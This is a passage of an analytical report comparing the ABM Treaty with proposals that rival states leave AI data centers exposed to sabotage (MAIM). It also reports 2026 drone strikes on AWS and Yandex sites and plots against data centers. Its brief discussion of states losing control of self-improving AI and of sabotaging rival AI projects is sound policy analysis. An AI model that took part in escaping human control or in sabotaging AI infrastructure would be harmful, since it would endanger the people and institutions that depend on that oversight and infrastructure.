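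Putin also said he thought the Americans had seen no need to consider Russia's opinion because, after the Soviet collapse, it depended on foreign loans and its army was in a sorry state. He called that reasoning understandable and said "we ourselves are to blame". In 2001 he had not mentioned Russia's weakness as a reason for his restraint.

He contradicted his earlier statement more directly when he warned that, if Russia did nothing, the United States would eventually be able to intercept every Russian missile, making Russia's nuclear forces worthless. The American system could then engage about 11 warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears*, the system would not be effective against Russia's arsenal, but Moscow had long been concerned about a first strike backed by missile defenses.

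Putin had another reason to exaggerate, since Russians were to vote in a presidential election on March 18. Brookings' *Putin on the nukes* argues that he aimed the speech mainly at them because he had little to offer that would improve their lives. His account of the history was also selective. He claimed that the United States had rejected all of Russia's proposals, but John Tefft, a former American ambassador quoted in RFE/RL's annotation, said that Russia had walked out of talks on measures to build confidence in NATO's missile defenses.

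### Did the withdrawal cause them?

The weapons have different histories, and Putin's explanation fits some of them much better than others.

| Weapon | Link to missile defense | Other reasons to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmat, a heavy ICBM | Short boost phase; can fly over the South Pole, away from American radars | Russia needed a replacement for the aging SS-18 |
| Avangard, a hypersonic glider | Maneuvers on its way to the target instead of following a predictable arc | Soviet engineers had begun such a glider in the 1980s |
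| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | Flies low, and far enough to go around defenses | Prestige; a chance to develop small reactors |
| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone | Avoids missile defenses entirely | A giant nuclear torpedo was a Soviet idea of the early 1950s |
| Kinzhal, a missile launched from aircraft | Speed and maneuvers might beat regional defenses | A range of about 2,000 km makes it useful in a European war |

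Putin's claim that Russia's new weapons were a response to the US withdrawal is weakest for Sarmat and Kinzhal. Sarmat replaces the SS-18s, which were wearing out, and Russia would have wanted a new heavy missile whatever the Americans did. Kinzhal, adapted from a short-range army missile, is a weapon for wars near Russia. Putin called it invincible, but Ukraine shot one down with an American Patriot system in May 2023.

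Avangard is the most revealing of the five because much of the work on it must have predated the US withdrawal. In the speech, Putin quoted his own announcement from February 2004 that Russia had successfully tested a hypersonic weapon able to change height and direction. That was 20 months after the withdrawal took effect and five months before the United States put its first interceptor in a silo. Engineers could hardly have designed and flown such a weapon from nothing in 20 months.

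But the Soviet Union had started its glider in response to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, while the ABM Treaty was still in force. Soviet leaders funded the work because they feared that the United States would leave the treaty or find a way around it. This history is evidence against the claim that the withdrawal caused the program, but it supports the broader claim that missile defense led to it.

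The designs of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, also suggest that Russia was worried about future missile defenses. An ordinary ICBM can already reach the United States in about half an hour, while Burevestnik would take many hours and Poseidon might take days. The United States worked on a nuclear-powered cruise missile in the 1950s and 1960s but canceled it in 1964, partly because ICBMs could do the job better. A government would have little military reason to revive the idea unless it thought that defenses might someday stop its ICBMs. A slow weapon that avoids interceptors adds little while a country's existing missiles can get through, and national pride and lobbying by weapons designers may also have played a part.

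Missile defense probably shaped Avangard, Burevestnik and Poseidon, and influenced some features of Sarmat. The withdrawal made it harder for Russian planners to assume that American defenses would stay small, which gave them a reason to fund and finish projects that might otherwise have remained designs. It is impossible to know whether an amended treaty with a limit of 100 interceptors would have stopped these projects.

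Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, wrote in June 2002 that the withdrawal would not cause an arms race with Russia. He was right about the number of deployed warheads for two decades, because Russia reduced its force and declared in February 2018 that it had met the New START limits. McNamara had expected Moscow to respond to an American defense with many more missiles, but it responded to a much smaller defense with a few new kinds of missiles.

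### China's buildup

China had more reason than Russia to worry about a limited American missile defense because it had few ICBMs, and it had long opposed the American plans. RFE/RL (2001) reported that Bush and Putin each discussed the decision with the Chinese leader, Jiang Zemin, on the day of the notice.

Russian analysts had expected China to build more missiles. One of them, Alexander Pikayev, said before the withdrawal that China had adopted a $10 billion program in reaction to American plans. He feared that a larger Chinese arsenal would also threaten Russia and might lead it to leave the INF Treaty. An American defense against North Korea could thus lead China to build more weapons, and Russia to respond by doing the same.

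China's arsenal has grown to more than 600 warheads, but most of that growth has come since about 2020, long after the United States left the treaty. China was modernizing its missiles before 2001, and it now has the money and the ambition for a larger force. Concern about American defenses is a plausible reason why China has put several warheads on some of its missiles and tested gliders, but it does not explain why the fastest growth came so late.

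### After New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026. The previous September, Putin had offered to keep its central limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington declined, preferring a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Since February, no treaty has limited the two largest nuclear arsenals, for the first time in more than half a century.

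The United States gave up a limit on Russia partly because of a country outside the agreement, as it had in 2001. The argument is stronger this time, because China has hundreds of warheads, whereas North Korea had no ICBM when Bush gave notice. But China has little incentive to accept limits while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads (AP, *Trump, Xi, and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026), so waiting for China may mean having no limits at all.

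Some smaller agreements survive. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said in June that his government would not dismantle the arrangements covering missile launches and large strategic exercises, and that the hotlines still worked (Kunitsyna, *Рябков заявил о сохранении элементов стратегической стабильности с США*). In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The dialogue has no date, venue or agenda (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*).

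Russia now describes Golden Dome as a program for fighting in space. On October 21, 2026, Konstantin Vorontsov, a Foreign Ministry official, told a UN General Assembly committee that the United States would soon place weapons in orbit. He said the aim was to be able to use or threaten force in space, from space and against objects there (RIA Novosti, *США планируют развернуть в космосе средства поражения, заявили в МИД*, 2026). Trump's order does call for interceptors in orbit. In 2001 Putin could say that Russia's missiles would get through whatever the United States built, but his officials now object to American weapons that might strike first.

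## What would an agreement to leave AI compute exposed look like?

The proposal to leave AI data centers open to attack comes mainly from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They argue that rival states will threaten to disable one another's most dangerous AI projects. To keep that standoff stable, they suggest an understanding, similar to the ABM Treaty, that nobody will fortify compute, the chips and data centers that train and run AI systems.

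### Why a state might threaten a rival's AI project

"Superintelligence Strategy" defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built and controlled one could speed up all its military research at once. It might gain a "strategic monopoly", enough power to dictate terms even to nuclear-armed rivals. One weapon the paper describes is a missile defense good enough to remove a rival's ability to strike back. In 2000 Russian officials feared that American defenses would eventually do this.

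The state might also lose control of what it built. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. It gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster, they would fit a decade of development into a year. The paper argues that a state running such a process at full speed would very probably lose control of it.

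A government therefore has a reason to stop a rival's project whether it expects the project to succeed or to go wrong. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable its project before it succeeds, by anything from covert interference to open attack. A state that is sure enough of this does not make the bid. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe that the AI superpowers are already in this position.

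The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, a case cited as a precedent for preventive action. But it did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A government can foresee the danger of a rival's project and still decide that attacking it would be worse.

### The proposed understanding

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM requires states only to recognize their situation, not to negotiate lengthy treaties. They still want governments to maintain it deliberately, and they cite the ABM Treaty as an example. They write that the superpowers saw that missile defenses could undermine deterrence and therefore agreed to remain vulnerable to each other. Their account ends in 1972 and omits the US withdrawal in 2002.

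*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes such an agreement in one sentence: "Formal understandings not to pursue such fortifications help keep the standoff steady." It does not define a fortification or suggest terms for leaving the agreement. Its other recommendations add some detail. Governments would put large data centers far from cities, make clear which projects they would act against, and accept inspections that distinguish those projects from everyday AI services.

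A defender of the paper went further in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's critical article, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. The commenter suggested that states might agree to concentrate their compute even when the technology no longer required it, disclose how much they had and where, and not harden it against attack.

A state that wanted to escape this vulnerability would have to build underground. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that nobody can currently defend a data center on the surface against a major power's fastest missiles. They estimate that an underground one would cost several hundred billion dollars in total and take three to five times as long to build as a standard one. If a standard data center takes two years, rivals would have six to ten years to notice the project and stop it. Engineers would also have to cool one of the world's largest supercomputers below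 ground, and could hardly enlarge the site if the next AI system needed ten times as many chips.

The paper shows no calculation for these figures. The delay is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost. The largest technology companies together already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers and other equipment, but a state that lost four years to digging could fall behind rivals that kept building on the surface. Both estimates are for protection against a superpower. Walls, guards and air defenses meant to stop a small attacker would be far cheaper and quicker to build.

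The paper argues that a promise not to bury AI compute could be useful even if burial makes no sense, because rumors of a fortified site could still frighten a rival. The history of Safeguard also suggests that governments find it easiest to give up what they do not much want. But a government may later come to want what it gave up, as the United States did with missile defense.

### Rogue actors and exposed sites

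Hendrycks and colleagues use "rogue actors" to mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They argue that deterrence can restrain superpowers but that rogue actors "are less predictable", so states must limit what those actors can do. They propose keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI models away from rogue actors.

This is hard to reconcile with the request to leave data centers exposed. A rival government would have to consider how the owner might respond before disabling a data center, but a terrorist group might not care. Denying the group advanced chips would not remove the ordinary weapons it may already have. Moving data centers to remote areas protects the people who would have lived nearby, but not the data centers.

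In the terms of the ABM debate, the authors accept a limited defense for information. They want AI companies to guard their models well enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and disloyal employees, but not the most capable states. They think trying to keep out a superpower could take years, drive away foreign researchers and make an attack by a rival more likely.

They do not propose the same standard for the buildings, though it would be a natural extension of their argument. Senator Fulbright objected in 1967 that McNamara's thin shield would not stay thin, and the same objection would apply to this standard.

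### Where the ABM analogy holds and fails

Reinforced data centers resemble interceptors in one important respect. They harm nobody, but they may free their owner to do something its rivals fear. It would be as natural to defend them today as it was for Kosygin to defend missile defenses early on, and the same reply applies, that the state fortifying its data centers is also building the AI inside them.

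Large data centers also resemble ABM radars in being slow to build and hard to hide from satellites, so each party would probably have some warning if the other prepared to break out of the agreement.

| | ABM Treaty | Proposed understanding on data centers |
|---|---|---|
| What stays exposed | Cities and most of the country | The most advanced AI projects |
| What each side could still protect | Missiles in hardened silos, submarines at sea, one ABM site | The authors do not specify |
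| What exposure preserves | The ability to retaliate after an attack | The ability to stop a project before it succeeds |
| Who owns the restricted technology | Governments | Mostly private companies in the United States |
| Weapons needed to exploit exposure | Long-range nuclear missiles | Conventional or cyber weapons could be enough |

The ABM Treaty left people exposed, while each superpower protected its weapons in hardened silos and submarines so that it could still retaliate after a first strike. An AI agreement would expose the strategic asset itself, the compute. Arms controllers usually consider that dangerous because a valuable, vulnerable asset invites a first strike. START II would have banned ICBMs with several warheads for the same reason.

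Data centers differ from missiles because a state does not necessarily need its own data centers to disable someone else's. A state that lost its data centers could still use its armed forces and intelligence services to disable the attacker's, which reduces the temptation to strike first. The temptation would return if those forces and services came to depend on the same data centers, or if one side believed that disabling its rival's data centers would give it enough time to win.

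Threatening a remote data center is much easier to justify morally than threatening cities with nuclear retaliation, which Reagan disliked relying on. But the threat is also easier to carry out. Nobody wants to test a nuclear threat, whereas a government might persuade itself on thin evidence that disabling a data center was worth the risk, and so attack a country that had attacked nobody.

The US government could comply with the ABM Treaty by not building missile defenses, but to leave privately owned data centers exposed, it would have to stop companies from protecting their own property. The same chips can also train a model one month and serve customers the next, so an attack on a military project could interrupt services that civilians depend on. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that inspections will help rivals tell these uses apart.

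### Does mutual vulnerability exist, and can rivals observe it?

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that AI powers can hold one another's projects at risk in the way MAIM requires. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, and conclude that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. A state might also hide its project, spread it over many sites, or rebuild it after an attack.

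The attacker would also have to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

They also describe an alternative in which the United States would harden its AI projects, conceal its progress and threaten massive retaliation against anyone who interfered. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. The alternative would still allow the United States to win the AI race, and officials attracted to that possibility would dislike an agreement on exposed compute as much as Douglas Feith and Robert Joseph disliked the ABM Treaty.

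In the comments on the article, someone writing as one of the paper's authors replied that states could treat fully automated AI research as a red line. The commenter argued that it would probably take months and be noticeable, leaving time to disrupt it, and that governments could clarify other red lines through talks. The defender who had suggested concentrating compute admitted that nuclear deterrence is much more stable than MAIM, but maintained that states can already severely disrupt any large AI project and should work to preserve that ability as the technology changes.

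That second reply makes the understanding against fortification more important than it appears in the original paper. If AI projects may become harder to disable, states cannot assume mutual vulnerability will last on its own. They would have to preserve it deliberately, perhaps by giving up protection that had become practical and affordable.

Even if states can disable one another's projects, they may not know when to do it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that better algorithms can matter as much as chips and data centers, so counting the hardware is not enough. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model it had developed for much less than its American competitors spent. Progress might also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to confirm, or in too many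 laboratories for them to watch.

A false alarm or a missed breakthrough could be dangerous. In the commentary's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence and attacks. A government that fears it has missed a real breakthrough may also act on suspicion, and a rival that expects this may attack first.

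Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a site and report only whether it complies, without revealing its secrets. They call the idea speculative, and AI Frontiers objects to relying on tools that do not yet exist.

These doubts are less damaging to a ban on fortification than to MAIM as a whole. A rival can detect excavation or a missile battery by satellite without knowing what a particular AI model can do. But leaving a data center exposed deters its owner only if the rival can tell when to act, and satellite images of the building will not show that.

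*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if key decision-makers already believe in MAIM, and that advances in chips and algorithms will probably make it temporary. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last decades, and they hope the danger of sabotage will push states toward openness and verification in the meantime. An agreement on exposed compute might therefore need to last only a few years, whereas the ABM Treaty had no end date.

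### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have no known agreement that limits the hardening of data centers. Their talks have dealt with AI safety, warnings about incidents and human control of military decisions.

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) from CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University. At their September summit in Washington, they established the dialogue and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that gives the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits".

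Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have likened the channel to a Cold War hotline, but it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it. By mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel could still be useful under MAIM if it helped one government assure the other that an accident was not sabotage. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed the ABM Treaty.

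Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The two governments also agreed to prepare an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The account does not mention data centers or any limit on protecting them.

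The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not include this agreement, and neither government has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Even if both governments honor the agreement, it restricts how they use AI in war and leaves them free to fortify the data centers.

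The American position also makes a promise to keep compute exposed unlikely. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Shenzhen, Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. A government that relies on its lead for protection has little reason to make that lead easier for a rival to threaten. By contrast, the Soviet Union already had more ICBMs than the United States when Nixon signed the ABM Treaty.

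## Do terrorists and smaller states threaten data centers?

Smaller states attacked data centers in two wars in 2026. Terrorists and lone extremists have plotted against data centers and threatened people connected with them, but none is publicly known to have destroyed one. The military strikes all took place in the Persian Gulf, Russia and Ukraine, not in the United States or China, whose compute an agreement would most need to cover.

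### Iran's strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Before sunrise on March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from another strike damaged a third AWS site in Bahrain the same morning, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense research institute RUSI. The commentary describes the attack as the first use of physical weapons against the public cloud.

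The three sites went offline. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Six months later, in September, AWS announced that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" that customers had kept only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had already recovered by restoring backups in other regions or copying data they could still reach.

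An AI company could protect a trained model in the same way, by keeping a copy somewhere else, though it could not copy the chips. The company would therefore lose computing power and time in such an attack, but probably not the models it had already built.

Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to identify how such centers supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". This explanation is odd, because a strike would reveal little about what a data center does. If RUSI is right about the debris, Iran may not have aimed at that building at all. The American military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence tasks. But AWS would not comment, and it is not publicly known whether the damaged sites handled any military work. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew either.

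The same commentary suggests more convincing motives. The Gulf states had attracted technology companies by presenting themselves as safe places to invest, and the strikes damaged that reputation. The strikes also hurt companies that drive the American stock market, and made people feel the effects of the war when their payments stopped working. An Iranian news agency then published a list of "legitimate targets" that included Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. None of these motives depends on what an AI model can do, so a country with no interest in the AI race could have the same reasons to attack.

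Iran has since threatened a much more important AI site. In April its armed forces released a video about Stargate UAE, a large computing cluster that OpenAI and other American companies are helping to build in Abu Dhabi. The video showed a map of the site, whose location was not public. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the cluster was in that area, near an air base that hosts American troops. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables serving them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

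In 2001 American officials worried that Iran would one day be able to reach the United States with an ICBM. By 2026 American companies had built data centers close enough to Iran that it could damage them with drones.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Russia was the first to attack data centers in its war with Ukraine. A Russian strike in July 2026 damaged a major data center in Kyiv and forced several internet providers to suspend some or all of their services, according to *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026). After further Russian strikes on data centers in Kyiv, Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and much of its cloud computing. Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six data centers in four nights.

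| Night in October 2026 | Yandex site | What it housed |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Chervonenkis, the most powerful supercomputer Russia has disclosed, and Lyapunov, the third most powerful |
| 8–9 | Kaluga | Yandex's largest data center |
| 10–11 | Vladimir | The Galushkin supercomputer |

All three supercomputers went out of service indefinitely. Four computing specialists interviewed for Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), republished from the Russian outlet T-invariant, thought fire and smoke had probably done serious damage. Cleaning the machines could take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years because Russia has trouble buying them. Industry sources told the newspaper Kommersant that replacing the equipment could take up to six months. These are guesses from people in the industry,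 not figures from Yandex. They may also cover different equipment, since Yandex could restore its ordinary servers long before it found new AI chips.

The strikes disrupted email, payments and navigation across Russia. Some people with diabetes lost access to apps that monitor their blood sugar, according to The Insider, which also published *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026).

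On October 14 Ukraine attacked a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building at Balakovo in the Saratov region. Sberbank said its services were working normally, but users reported problems. Later that month Ukrainian drones hit Federal Tax Service facilities.

KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes the strikes as apparently aimed at Russia's AI plans. That may be partly right, since the first night's target housed two of Russia's three most powerful known supercomputers. But retaliation explains the strikes just as well, and a tax office is not an obvious target for slowing down AI research.

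Russia also had little frontier AI to lose. A Kremlin-aligned university estimated that Russia was as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. The Yandex supercomputers used A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, expected the strikes to set Russia back further but have minimal effect on the global AI race.

At least two of the three Yandex sites ran both AI and ordinary cloud services, so nobody could have attacked only the AI work there. RUSI raises a related problem in the law of war. An attacker may lawfully hit a site that serves both soldiers and civilians if the military benefit outweighs the civilian harm, but attackers often cannot compare the two because cloud companies do not publish where each customer's work runs and can move it between regions.

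The attacks suggest that large data centers on the surface are vulnerable to much more than a major power's fastest missiles. Russia and the Emirates failed to stop drones, which are much slower and cheaper, and the states that launched them are far behind the leaders in AI. For now, any site that a superpower could strike is likely also vulnerable to any country with drones that can reach it.

How well this evidence applies to a frontier AI site is less clear. Kaluga has a capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*, while the AI campus planned for the Emirates would have 5,000:

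5,000 ÷ 63 ≈ 79

Martin argues that size makes a data center harder to defend, but a few hits would probably disable a smaller share of a campus about 80 times as large. Nobody has yet attacked a campus of that size, and the American and Chinese mainlands are thousands of kilometers from the states that have carried out these strikes.

### Plans to disperse, bury and hide

A week after the Iranian strikes, Kahn quoted Chris McGuire, who had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. If the industry was going to invest even more heavily in the Middle East, McGuire said, "maybe it means missile defense on data centers". Several governments and companies are now considering similar defenses. The table separates what they have decided from what they have only discussed.

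| Measure | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the Emirati AI campus and putting parts underground | Under consideration | Anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters |
| Temporary state control of poorly protected Russian infrastructure | Putin signed the decree in August 2026 | Published decree |
| Bunkers for new strategic data centers in Russia | A ministry approved this as a recommendation in October | A document seen by Kommersant |
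| Netting against drones at Russian data centers | Operators have begun to install it | Press report |
| A Russian "doomsday" backup site | One executive's proposal | Public remarks |
| Underground data centers built by Rostelecom | Reported plan, with talks about a partner | Anonymous sources who spoke to the newspaper Vedomosti |

The Emirati plan matters most for AI. It concerns a 5-gigawatt campus, one of the largest AI projects outside the United States, which the Emirati company G42 is building with American partners. The original design put everything on 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi. Six people described the revision to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Four said the campus would now probably become a network of data centers spread across the country. Two said officials were considering putting the most sensitive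 data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Three said the redesign included air defenses.

Stargate UAE, the $30 billion, one-gigawatt first phase, should go ahead on its present site with some added protection. Reuters could not establish how close the Emirati government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. Without confirming or denying the report, G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details for security. Three days later, *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) also described the changes as under consideration, along with underground construction at Dubai's new airport.

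If the changes go ahead, some of the most advanced American AI chips will sit behind air defenses or underground in the United Arab Emirates, which agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to them. An agreement that covered only data centers in the United States and China would not apply to this campus.

Russia's rules go further. A decree by Putin lets the government take temporary control of critical infrastructure, including energy, transport and telecommunications, if the operator fails to protect it from drones and other threats. According to Russian media, the decree also affects data centers that serve government agencies, banks and major service providers. It does not require anyone to bury a data center. Putin signed it more than a month before the first Yandex strike, so it was a response to the wider drone campaign.

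The Digital Development Ministry's guidance favors burying only some data centers. It sorts important data centers into three groups: strategic sites whose loss would disrupt government functions for an hour or more, sites that matter to a region or an industry, and sites that matter mainly to the company that owns them. The Insider reports that the ministry recommends bunkers for strategic sites still under construction. For existing sites, it recommends adding layers of defenses and making the sites harder to see from the air. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026) adds that the guidance applies regardless of who owns the site.

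The ministry's categories are based on the harm an attack would do to public services, not on AI, so a database of tax records could qualify for a bunker before a supercomputer that trains AI models did. The advice about visibility would matter more to a rival, because camouflage against drones may also make a site harder to check by satellite.

Industry representatives told Kommersant that the measures would generally work, though they could raise prices by up to 10%. But there is reason to doubt the cheaper ones. Antoniuk reported that the Russian oil company Rosneft had admitted in a leaked document that many of the usual defenses against drones could not guarantee a site's safety.

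Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, seems mainly interested in keeping copies of data. On the day of the Balakovo strike, its deputy chairman, Valery Yermakov, called for a "doomsday" site to store backups, according to Meduza's *Russian telecom operator Rostelecom proposes ‘doomsday’ backup data center* (2026). In November sources at the company said it planned underground data centers, and another source said it was discussing one with the mining company Nornickel. Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026) quotes a Rostelecom source who ranked burial as the last of three levels of protection, after backup copies and spreading services across several sites. A backup vault needs few AI chips, so it would worry a rival much less than a buried training site.

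Companies in the United States, China and Europe have already put data centers in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers, so a ban on underground compute would have to deal with existing sites from the start. These sites are probably far smaller and shallower than the fortified one whose cost Hendrycks and colleagues estimated.

### Plots and threats in the United States

The clearest terrorist plot against a data center predates the AI boom. In January 2021 Seth Pendley, a 28-year-old Texan, told an informant he planned to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. He hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet" and believed the FBI and the CIA used the center's servers. An undercover FBI employee gave him fake explosives that April, and agents arrested him. He received a ten-year sentence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to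 Attack Data Centers*.

Pendley's case shows intent to attack a data center but shows little about the ability to do so. He never had a working bomb, and no single building carries close to 70% of the internet.

In February 2025, police in Tennessee arrested a man after a friend reported that he had talked about burning down a Memphis data center owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to the police affidavit in Fortune's *A 25-year-old man is charged with an act of terrorism* (2025), he said friends had talked him out of it and he had thrown away the material he had bought.

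In 2026 the violence was directed at people. On April 6 someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center in his district, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Four days later, prosecutors say, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. In June police arrested five people over an alleged plot to attack the crowd at a sports event at the White House with guns and explosive-carrying drones. Grievances in the group included data centers' water use and the Jeffrey Epstein files, according to the Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026).

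That last case is worrying because, if the charges are true, a small group of Americans thought it could use armed drones, the kind of weapon that Iran and Ukraine used against data centers. But the police stopped the group, and making a drone that can hurt a crowd is easier than disabling a large industrial site.

Estimates of the wider threat are rough. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Princeton researchers counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centers. The Soufan Center, which studies political violence, found hundreds of threatening posts online, but they were a small fraction of the discussion. A study by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point warns that attackers may turn to less protected people and places as companies guard their executives and headquarters. It offers a theory of how anti-AI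 violence could arise but does not predict how often it will. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* urges governments to take the threat seriously without exaggerating it. Most opponents of data centers act lawfully and object to things like noise, water use and electricity prices.

The federal government is paying more attention. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Emerge as Vulnerable Targets* (2026) reported that the FBI had stepped up its contact with data center operators by April 2026. SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Backlash Grows* (2026) reported that internal FBI and Homeland Security documents described an emerging threat of "anti-tech extremism". These are signs of official concern, but agencies that look for a threat tend to find more of it.

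Attacks on other infrastructure give a better idea of what non-state groups can do. *From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism*, a review of fifty years of such attacks in the United States, counts 239 arsons and bombings by two environmental and animal rights groups between 1995 and 2010. Homeland Security recorded 163 direct physical attacks on the electric grid in 2022, up 77% from 2021. Some Americans clearly want to damage infrastructure, and some of them succeed. Even a reinforced data center would depend on grid equipment outside its walls.

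Iran could also act inside the United States through sympathizers or hackers. A federal bulletin from June 2026, reported by Good Morning America, listed 14 attacks and threats linked to Iran's proxies, hackers or lone attackers since the war began. They included a shooting in Texas and a cyberattack that wiped more than 200,000 systems and devices at a medical technology company. The Good Morning America report describes no attack on a data center. The cyberattack did more damage to American computers than any known terrorist plot against a data center, and thicker walls or air defenses would not have stopped it.

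All of these non-state cases are American. They are no guide to the threat in China, where the government controls what the press reports about political violence and a foiled plot against a data center might never become public.

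## Could an AI power cite such threats to harden its compute?

An AI power could adapt the American note of December 2001 with few changes. Suppose the United States and China had agreed to leave their most advanced compute exposed, and one of them later wanted to protect it. Its invented note might read:

> We regard our relations with the other party as cooperative. Since we signed this agreement, however, a number of states and armed groups have obtained drones and missiles that can disable a data center, and several governments used them that way in 2026. Our economy and our armed forces depend on these sites. The agreement forbids us to defend them against attackers who never signed it. We have therefore decided to build the defenses our compute requires.

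The first sentence contains no accusation against the other party, which therefore has nothing to deny. The other party also cannot remove the threat with a concession, because the threat comes from outsiders. The last sentence, like the conclusion of the 2001 note, puts no limit on the defenses.

The complaint would be partly justified, since a site left vulnerable to a rival is vulnerable to others too. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) arrive at much the same security standard as Hendrycks and colleagues, strong enough to stop non-state actors but not rival states. They ask how AI development can be "exposed to sabotage by the right actors" and leave the question open. They are thinking mostly of spies and stolen models. Buildings may be harder to expose selectively, since a wall that stops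 a terrorist's drone also stops the same drone sent by a rival.

### Stronger and weaker than in 2001

An AI power that cited the strikes on Amazon and Yandex data centers to justify protecting its own would have more relevant evidence than the United States had. In 2001 the State Department used an attack with airliners to support a defense against missiles.

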